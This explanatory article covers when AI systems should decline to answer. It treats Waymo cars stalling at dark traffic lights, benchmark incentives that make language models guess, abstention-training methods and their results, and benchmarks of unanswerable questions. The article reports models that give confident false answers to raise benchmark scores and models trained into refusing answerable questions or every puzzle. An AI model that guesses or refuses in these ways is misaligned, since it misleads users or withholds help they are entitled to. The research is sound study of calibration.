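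In late 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, or about 33,000 a day. If half were in the Bay Area, each day of the pause probably cancelled at least 16,000 rides, most of which would likely have gone well. But one blocked street can delay hundreds of people, including ambulance crews, while passengers can usually postpone a ride or take a bus. Given a day's warning and an official request to stay at home, pausing early was the better choice.

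### When every car asks at once

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a large, unexpected power outage turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the traffic jams. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited in the road while staff worked through the backlog.

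An example with invented numbers shows how a system that is usually confident can still overwhelm its staff. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote workers, and each request takes one minute to answer. The workers can handle 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car requests help once every five hours, so the fleet makes 200 requests an hour and keeps three or four workers busy. Because the cars run into unrelated problems at different times, more than ten need help at once less than 0.1% of the time.

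During a power cut, each moving car reaches 20 dark traffic lights an hour. If the software is confident enough to cross 90% of them without help, the other 10% produce two requests per car per hour, or 2,000 for the whole fleet. That is more than three times what the workers can handle.

The backlog eventually levels off because stopped cars make no new requests. This happens when only 300 cars are still moving, together making 600 requests an hour. The other 700 are stopped at intersections, each waiting about 70 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. About 440 cars would already be stopped after the first half hour.

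| | Ordinary day | Power cut, help at 1 light in 10 | Power cut, help at 1 light in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per moving car per hour | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Requests per hour with all cars moving | 200 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Workers needed to keep up | 4 | 34 | 9 |
| Cars stopped at a time | About 3 | About 700 | About 10 |

This is correlated abstention, in which many systems decline at the same time for the same reason. It can be hard to see in average figures. The imaginary fleet makes about 1.75 million requests in an ordinary year, and a six-hour power cut would add at most 12,000, less than 1%. A company that looked only at its yearly request rate would conclude that ten workers were more than enough.

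Hiring 34 workers would solve the problem in the example, but most of them would have nothing to do on most days. A cheaper solution, shown in the last column of the table, is for the software to ask about one dark light in 40 instead of one in ten, so that the same ten workers could keep up. Small changes in the confidence threshold have a large effect because they determine whether requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

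Waymo chose this kind of solution. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller, and would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. One message about an outage can replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. However, the cars would then cross more intersections without a check, including some where the software previously had low confidence. Whether this is safe depends on how often staff used to answer "no". If they confirmed nearly every request, the checks caused delays and made the cars very little safer.

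Extra requests for help are harder to avoid in a flood. The same rule applies at every dark traffic light, but flooded streets differ in depth and current, so a car cannot determine from a citywide flood warning whether it can cross a particular street.

### When stopping is a safe way to decline

Chow's rule for when to answer, as calculated earlier, gave declining a score of 0. For a chatbot that is often close enough, since the user is no worse off than before asking. A stopped car can do harm, so its score should be negative. Let going on safely earn 1 point, going on wrongly cost L points, and stopping cost D points. The car should go on if

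p − (1 − p) × L > −D,

where p is the probability that going on is safe. Rearranging gives

p > (L − D)/(1 + L).

Suppose a car gains 1 point for going on without a mistake and loses 99 for making one. If stopping has no penalty, the car should go on only when p, its probability of avoiding a mistake, is above 0.99. The threshold falls to 0.90 if stopping loses 9 points, and to 0.50 if it loses 49. Because the penalty for stopping varies from place to place, a car that uses the same threshold everywhere will stop too readily in some places or too rarely in others.

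Stopping does almost no harm in a parking space but a lot in the only open lane of a flooded street. The harm also grows with the number of cars that have already stopped, since traffic can get around one taxi at an intersection but not around five. Each stop may be reasonable by itself even as the fleet blocks a neighbourhood. To set the threshold for stopping correctly, the software would need data on what the other cars are doing.

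Under the formula, a traffic buildup alone does not justify driving into deep water. In San Antonio, an error could have killed a passenger, so stopping on the flooded 40 mph road would have been far better than continuing. The same applies to freeway closures, where an error could kill a worker. In both cases, though, the safest place to stop was before the hazard. A car that recognizes a closed lane only after entering it may have to choose between stopping among construction vehicles and merging back into fast traffic.

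The highway patrol's traffic break was an easier case because the car only had to slow down and stay behind the police with everyone else. Stopping or slowing is usually safe when other drivers expect it, but much less safe when only one car does it, particularly on a freeway, where the drivers behind are travelling fast and may not notice in time.

Companies can also make stops less disruptive, so that cars do not have to take greater risks to avoid them. A car could leave the lane before asking for help, turn back while the road behind is still clear, or choose streets with more room to pull over when rain is likely. On Oak Street, even moving to the kerb might have cleared the passable lane.

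New California rules also let emergency officials clear an area by declaring a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, Sierra Daily News reports. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, a company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid an area.

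An electronic boundary is an exact limit that cars outside it can easily obey. But cars already inside it may have stopped because their software could not find a safe way to continue. During a power cut like the one in the example, an order to leave would reach 700 cars that were already waiting for a worker to answer a question. The order would work only if the cars could get out of the way without individual help.

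## Training language models to decline questions

Language models tend to make something up when they don't know an answer, even though "I don't know" is easy to write and, unlike a stopped vehicle, doesn't block a road. In November 2025 researchers asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong answers, including the name of an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

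### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran this small test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining creates the tendency to hallucinate and that benchmarks preserve it.

Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training data, and a false statement can resemble the data as closely as a true one. No pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so a model can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training data. But it can easily write a sentence that gives a date.

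To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with classifying them. Suppose a test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones. A language model can serve as the classifier if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain cut-off. They prove that

rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × error rate as a classifier − |V|/|E| − δ.

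Here |V| is the number of valid responses to a question and |E| the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off, and pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is only about 0.005. A model that often can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate many false ones.

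Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This lower bound holds even if the data contain no errors and many examples of declining to answer. Capital cities appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

Developers can correct this tendency in later stages of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's rule, L is then 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours guessing.

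On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate above 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The table gives the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

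| Model | Right, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 28% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 44% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 47% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 30% / 20% |

For every model, the safeguard removed at least about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it, because it removed some right answers too.

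As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which give the model the test's scoring rules. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns t, and a wrong answer earns 0. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with threshold t and L = t/(1 − t), so giving 0.75 points for declining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for mistakes.

With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, even L = 0, where the models used the check to choose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

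However, telling the models about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. They declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 somewhat older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded even less to stated penalties. When told that they would lose up to 100 points for a mistake, these models typically declined fewer than 1% of maths, medical and science questions and got more than 10% wrong. The two experiments used different questions, so they don't establish that newer models respond better. Open rubrics are also unlike ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be for them.

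### Turning a preference into a training score

Developers publish rules about uncertainty, but the rules don't specify how unsure a model should be before it declines a question. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, they should be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

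By Chow's rule, a model that is 60% confident should answer if a wrong answer would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. A ranking doesn't provide a confidence threshold for answering, but training a model to decline forces the developer to choose one, even if only indirectly.

R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method from 2024, sets the threshold indirectly. Zhang and colleagues describe how they applied it:

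1. The starting model answers every training question.
2. A second model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong.
3. The developer builds a training example from the question, the reference answer and a statement of certainty. The statement is "I am sure" if the starting model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples and, in use, treats "I am unsure" as declining.

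The trained model writes whichever statement it assigns the higher probability, so in effect it should decline when its chance of being right seems to be below one half. But the labels describe the model before training, and training changes it. A developer who later improves the model has to collect new labels.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores responses that the model produces during training. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote a group of five responses to each question. Training made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The table shows how far each kind of response scores from the average in two invented groups.

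| Five responses to one question | Right answer | Declining | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 declined, 3 wrong | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 right, 1 declined, 1 wrong | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Training encourages the model to decline the question it usually gets wrong and discourages it from declining the one it usually gets right. It also encourages right answers to both, so TruthRL improves the model's answers while teaching it to decline.

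### Heavier penalties for mistakes

Mohamadi and colleagues propose a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the same scores except that a mistake loses L points, where the developer chooses L. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Each puzzle gave statements that five to seven people made about one another, and the model had to work out who was lying. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were logically more complex. The researchers trained a separate model for each value of L.

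| Penalty for a mistake | Puzzles declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 84% |
| 1 | About 20% | 95% |
| 10 | About 33% | Above 99% |
| 20 | All | No answers |

The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles and about 10% of the easy ones. It had learned something close to a capability exclusion for hard puzzles, although the developer had not specified where to draw the boundary.

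The model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline every puzzle, even though a better strategy was available. Under that same penalty, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.56 points per puzzle, while declining everything earns 0. About 80 steps into training, the model trained at 10 was also declining 97% of easy puzzles, and that share didn't fall to 10% until step 300. A developer who stopped training early might have concluded that the method didn't work.

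The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition maths. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% of problems, while right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%, a worthwhile trade-off for almost any use.

A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of problems and its right answers fell to about 63%. Compared with the model trained with a penalty of 1, it lost about seven right answers for each additional mistake it avoided. The higher penalty would be the better choice only where a mistake does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

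An application can get answers to some of the declined problems by passing them to a less cautious model. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged five models from the strictest to the most permissive and accepted the first answer any of them gave. On the maths problems, this chain got 90% right with an average of 1.58 queries. The model trained without a penalty got 91% right by voting over 16 attempts, about ten times as many queries.

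The chain was less useful for avoiding mistakes. Its last model had learned to answer every problem, and the full chain got 10% of problems wrong. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, close to what the model trained with a penalty of 1 achieved alone.

### Separating better answers from better refusals

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and withhold answers with low confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with abstention training, using three open models of 7 or 8 billion weights and three sets of factual questions, which the models answered without consulting documents. A trained model answers a fixed share of questions, so the researchers adjusted the confidence threshold on the starting model until it answered the same share.

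They first tested three confidence estimators. The simplest averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. Another, P(True), compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" when asked whether its proposed answer is true.

The third, semantic entropy, samples ten more answers and groups them by meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

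where the sum runs over all groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

At the same coverage, one system can make fewer mistakes than another because it answers better or because it chooses better which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate these two abilities with an exact formula. Let c be the coverage, and let r₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. The selective risk r is

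r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of the starting model's mistakes that training corrected, minus the number of correct answers that training spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly.

The formula follows from counting mistakes. The system's remaining mistakes are the starting model's mistakes minus both the net number that training corrected and the number the system avoided by declining. Dividing the remaining mistakes by the number of answers gives the selective risk.

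The following table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The numbers are the published percentages scaled to 1,000 questions.

| | TruthRL | Threshold on semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 727 | 727 |
| Starting model's mistakes | 398 | 398 |
| Mistakes avoided by declining | 235 | 237 |
| Net mistakes corrected by better answers | 45 | 0 |
| Remaining mistakes | 118 | 161 |
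| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

Both systems declined 273 questions and chose them about equally well. TruthRL made 43 fewer mistakes because training had improved its answers.

The average over all three models and question sets shows the same pattern. Distinguishing ability was 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% for the threshold on semantic entropy, but only 74.84% with P(True) and 59.47% with the average log-probability. A comparison with a weak confidence estimator would therefore have wrongly suggested that abstention training was much better at choosing what to decline. TruthRL's gain in answering ability averaged 5.07 percentage points.

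When the trained model refuses a question, it gives no answer to check, so this measure of distinguishing ability uses the starting model's answer instead. The measure therefore only approximates what the trained model would have got wrong. Still, differences of well under one point give little reason to think that TruthRL had learned to recognize its mistakes better than an external estimator could.

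### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer can train the model for accuracy and decide separately when it should decline. Zhang and colleagues call this approach Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). During training, the model earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". After training, a confidence estimator scores each answer, and the system withholds those that score below a threshold.

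The most consistent estimator was a probe that predicts whether an answer is right from the language model's internal state at the end of that answer. Fitting the probe requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, but running it then takes very little computation. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, but the language model has to write ten extra answers to every question.

The table compares average selective risk. In each row, all three systems answer the same share of questions.

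| Training method that sets the coverage | Model trained to abstain | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

UCPO is a variant of TruthRL that calculates the value of declining from each batch's results instead of using a fixed score. Both UCPO and R-Tuning did worse than a probe on the starting model, so a developer would have built a more reliable system with a simple filter than with either method.

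TruthRL was much harder to beat. Against three versions of TruthRL, each with a different score for declining, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. TAPS's risk was about 5 points lower on that model, but 0.3 points higher on average on the other two.

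Accuracy training can also make the model's own confidence signals less useful. This was clearest with Llama-3.1-8B, where P(True) and semantic entropy often became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who updates a model without refitting the probe could lose this benefit.

The experiments in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also favour a separate estimator. The researchers had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 training questions four times each, then trained an add-on to the same model to predict which of those 8,000 answers were right. On new TriviaQA questions, the add-on achieved 30.9% coverage with 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on calibrated P(True) scores.

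Reinforcement learning produced no clear gain in that study, but each run used only 504 questions, while Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 or 10,000 for each model. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the estimator than against reinforcement learning. Even the estimator scored worse than declining every question would have when the researchers applied it to a second set of questions.

### Why a trained answer rate is hard to change

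A developer can use the same model for a trivia game and a pharmacy if the threshold for answering is adjustable. A developer who builds abstention into the model needs another way to change how often it answers.

The obvious way is to change the score for declining and train again. If declining earns s points in TruthRL, answering is the better choice when p − (1 − p) > s, which gives

p > (1 + s)/2.

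Models trained with scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining should therefore answer when their confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across these scores in eight of nine settings. In some settings, a higher score for declining led the model to answer more questions.

Coverage did change abruptly at the bottom of the scale. When declining scored the same as a mistake (s = −1), models answered nearly everything. At s = −0.9, they should have declined only when their confidence was below 5%, but coverage fell sharply. Raising the score for declining further had little effect.

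Zhang and colleagues cite work that attributes this behaviour to a loss of training signal. For example, if the model declines in all five responses to a question, they all earn the same score, so none is above or below the average. The model then gets no information about whether an answer would have been right, and changing the value of s makes no difference.

Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one maths model on a mixture of penalties and told it which one applied. The share of problems it declined rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Applying an external threshold can make a trained model decline more questions, but it can't recover answers to questions the model has already declined.

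Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that their results don't argue against abstention training. TruthRL did better on average than a threshold applied to the same starting model, and on two of the three models it was about as good as TAPS. TruthRL may suit a developer who needs only one level of caution and doesn't want to maintain a separate estimator. The researchers present TAPS as a baseline that future abstention training should beat, because a method that gives up control over coverage should have some other advantage. They have not yet tested TAPS on larger models, questions with documents to consult, or tasks that require a series of actions.

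### Parts of a model that favour answering or declining

A probe can work only if the model's internal state contains some sign that an answer is unreliable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that lead it to answer despite such signs. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their test questions had no definite answer, and others came with text that lacked the necessary information.

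Before a model writes anything, it calculates a score for every token that could come first. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a refusal. A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases.

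The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions to decline. But the difference was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's processing units, ranging from fully open, which leaves the unit's output unchanged, to closed, which removes it. They tuned the gates to help the model separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. Units whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering, while those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open promote declining.

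In the median model, these two groups made up 5.2% of all units. The units that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that promote declining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up.

Moderately strengthening the late units lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Raising the confidence threshold has a similar tradeoff.

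Surprisingly, removing the units that promote answering made the models much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and it changed far more decisions from declining to answering than from answering to declining. These units evidently carry information about whether a question has an answer, so a developer can't fix overconfidence by deleting them.

Reading the units worked better than changing them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide from the units' outputs whether the model should answer. Correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and refusals of answerable questions fell from 32% to 13%. An existing detector that reads the model's internal state more broadly made the correct decision 79% of the time, so most of the gain may not depend on finding these particular units.

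The study covered only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. But when a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong, nothing in the question shows that the model should have declined. The results therefore help explain why models answer impossible questions, but they don't show that the same units respond to gaps in a model's own knowledge.

### How often leading models decline

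Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers the score. As of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. If partial answers count as declined, its coverage is about 91% and its selective risk about 13%.

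Fable appears to have improved a lot over the previous version. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and got 67% of questions right, so it got about 24% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The newer benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so comparing the two scores probably understates Fable's improvement.

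The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this is roughly 12 out of 21, so when the model fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines.

Google's Gemini 4 has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it answers fewer questions. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, so Gemini 4's net score is at most 64. Since Gemini 4 gives so few wrong answers, this means it gets at most about two thirds of the questions right and declines, or only partly answers, most of the rest.

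A low hallucination rate is therefore not enough to show that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and an even smaller model had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, at 1%. Models of that size usually know little, so they can achieve such low rates only by declining most questions.

The net score gives a mistake the same weight as a right answer. With a penalty of 9 per mistake, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, less than if it declined every question. Gemini 4 would score above zero if it gets more than about 27% of the questions right. Fable 5.2 might do as well as Gemini 4 if a confidence threshold limited it to answering the same share of questions, but testing that would require a confidence score for each of its answers.

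## Whether trained confidence holds on unfamiliar questions

Developers train confidence estimators on questions whose answers they can check, but users ask about other subjects too. For example, the estimator for Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* did well on trivia but poorly on a second set of questions.

### Early tests on new kinds of question

Kamath, Jia and Liang (*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, 2020) tested a small language model they had trained to find answers in Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the test questions came from the same source and half from a new one, such as news articles or web search results. The model answered 81% of the familiar questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the source. Declining every question from a new source would have discarded many right answers.

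The model's confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but not far enough. When it was 60% confident, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer the familiar questions and decline the unfamiliar ones. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each mistake, answering 100 questions would score 80 − 20 = 60 in the familiar group and 45 − 55 = −10 in the unfamiliar one. A confidence threshold can't separate these two groups, because the model is 60% confident in both.

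Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate program to predict the model's errors from the length of the paragraph, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They measured what share of questions each system could answer while staying 80% accurate. The share was 48% using the model's own confidence, 54% using a program trained only on familiar questions, and 56% when the program also trained on a second source, different from the new one in the test. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75%. The small gain from the second source came mostly when it was similar to the new one in the test.

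*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested whether a model can predict its success before it answers. The Anthropic researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model with 52 billion weights. They then trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that its answer would be right, a score they called P(IK), for "I know".

The table shows how well the score discriminated between questions the model could and could not answer. A random score would get 50%.

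| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |
| School maths problems | 62% | 75% |

The broader training included everything in the table except the school maths problems, and it improved discrimination on those as well.

Calibration carried over less well. After training on trivia alone, the model's confidence scores on new tasks were mostly too low, so a threshold chosen for trivia would have made it refuse too many questions it could answer. After the broader training, its scores on school maths were too high. Developers can't correct for such errors in advance unless they know the direction.

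The score did rise when the model was given relevant information. The model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%, although the confidence training had included no questions with articles attached.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

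In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They used each topic for either training or testing, so a model tested on ophthalmology might have trained on other branches of medicine. Before answering, each model had to predict its accuracy, measured as the probability it assigned to the correct option.

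Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so they gave almost no useful information about whether a model was right.

Yax and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and added a probe that converted their internal activity into a score between 0 and 1. The correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from using the probe's score instead of a written percentage.

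To find out what the trained score measured, they compared it with output consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option, whether right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − H/ln M.

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, calculated the same way as semantic entropy. The following examples each have four options, and A is correct.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
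|---|---|---|
| 100% for A | 1 | 1 |
| 100% for B | 0 | 1 |
| 50% for A, 50% for B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% for each option | 0.25 | 0 |

When the correct answer is A, a model that always picks A and a model that always picks B both have an output consistency of 1, although the second is always wrong.

Trained confidence mainly tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but tracked output consistency on questions farther from it. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

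The nominally new arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions. It consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and training included addition with one-digit numbers and multiplication by two-digit ones. On science or medicine questions, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy less closely and followed the consistency of their answers. The average correlation of 0.73 includes the arithmetic tests, so it partly reflects performance on familiar material.

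Yax and colleagues also measured how much each of 38,581 test questions resembled its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation between questions.

They suggest that the models learn two things. The first is how to read a property of their own internal state, which they learn early in training and can do for any question. The second is how well they do on particular topics, which lets them predict their results much as a teacher could predict a pupil's marks from past tests. This takes longer to learn and is of little use in a new subject.

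### When a model is consistently wrong

Consistency is still useful for abstention, because models tend to spread probability across the options when they don't know an answer. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It consistently picks the right option on 60 and a wrong option on 16, and it guesses at random on the other 24, getting 6 of them right. It makes 34 mistakes if it answers everything, but only 16 mistakes in 76 answers if it declines the 24 questions where its answers are inconsistent, a selective risk of 21%.

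Raising the threshold can't reduce the risk further, because the 16 firm mistakes have the same confidence score as the 60 firm right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 4, the system scores 60 − 16 × 4 = −4, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by declining everything. With an estimator that tracked accuracy, the system would also decline the 16 questions it got wrong and score 60.

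The medical questions show the same weakness. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options. On many questions its true chance of being right was much lower because it kept choosing the same wrong option, often with high confidence.

Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. A model learns from text that contains false statements, and it may assign as much confidence to a false statement as to a true one. If many websites wrongly described a poisonous mushroom as edible, a model could repeat the claim every time with no internal sign of uncertainty.

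Leading models make consistent errors too. When Kalai and colleagues had four of them answer every SimpleQA question twice and withhold answers that didn't match, the models still got between 9% and 20% of the questions wrong.

A developer can also measure a model's consistency without training anything. For multiple-choice questions, the developer can read it directly from the model's probabilities, and for open questions, they can estimate it from repeated answers using semantic entropy. If a trained estimator does no better than these measures on unfamiliar subjects, its main advantage there is needing less computation.

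The models in this study were small and answered without reasoning first. Working through a problem might expose a mistake that a model would otherwise repeat, especially in arithmetic. Larger models' confidence may also transfer better to new subjects. Kadavath and colleagues found that discrimination on new tasks generally improved with size, though their largest model was still far from perfect. Open-ended questions could also give different results, because a model without a list of options can be wrong in many more ways.

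### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions have no definite answer, however much a model knows. Recognizing them is a separate skill from recognizing one's own likely mistakes. When Kamath and colleagues used confidence thresholds to find questions that a paragraph didn't answer, their best method scored 54%, compared with 49% for always giving the most common response.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. The benchmark includes questions that:

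- have no known answer
- rest on a false premise
- concern events after the model's training
- depend on personal opinion
- lack a necessary detail
- leave the user's intention unclear

In one of their examples, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response is to ask for the weight.

The 20 models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. The share of unanswerable questions that models declined ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made hardly any difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion weights.

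Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems and reaching the right answer, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training had improved the answers. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised accuracy but did not improve abstention.

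The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The training may explain this, because it uses solvable problems and gives no credit for pointing out that a problem has no solution. An instruction describing when to decline helped both kinds of model. The researchers regard it as a practical aid that doesn't fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models from six families recognized unanswerable questions less reliably than people did, and that reasoning training had widened the gap between how well the models answered and how well they abstained. The 83 people in the comparison spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models usually identified the missing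 information in the first quarter of their reasoning, but then kept reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

### Changing a model's behaviour with one problem

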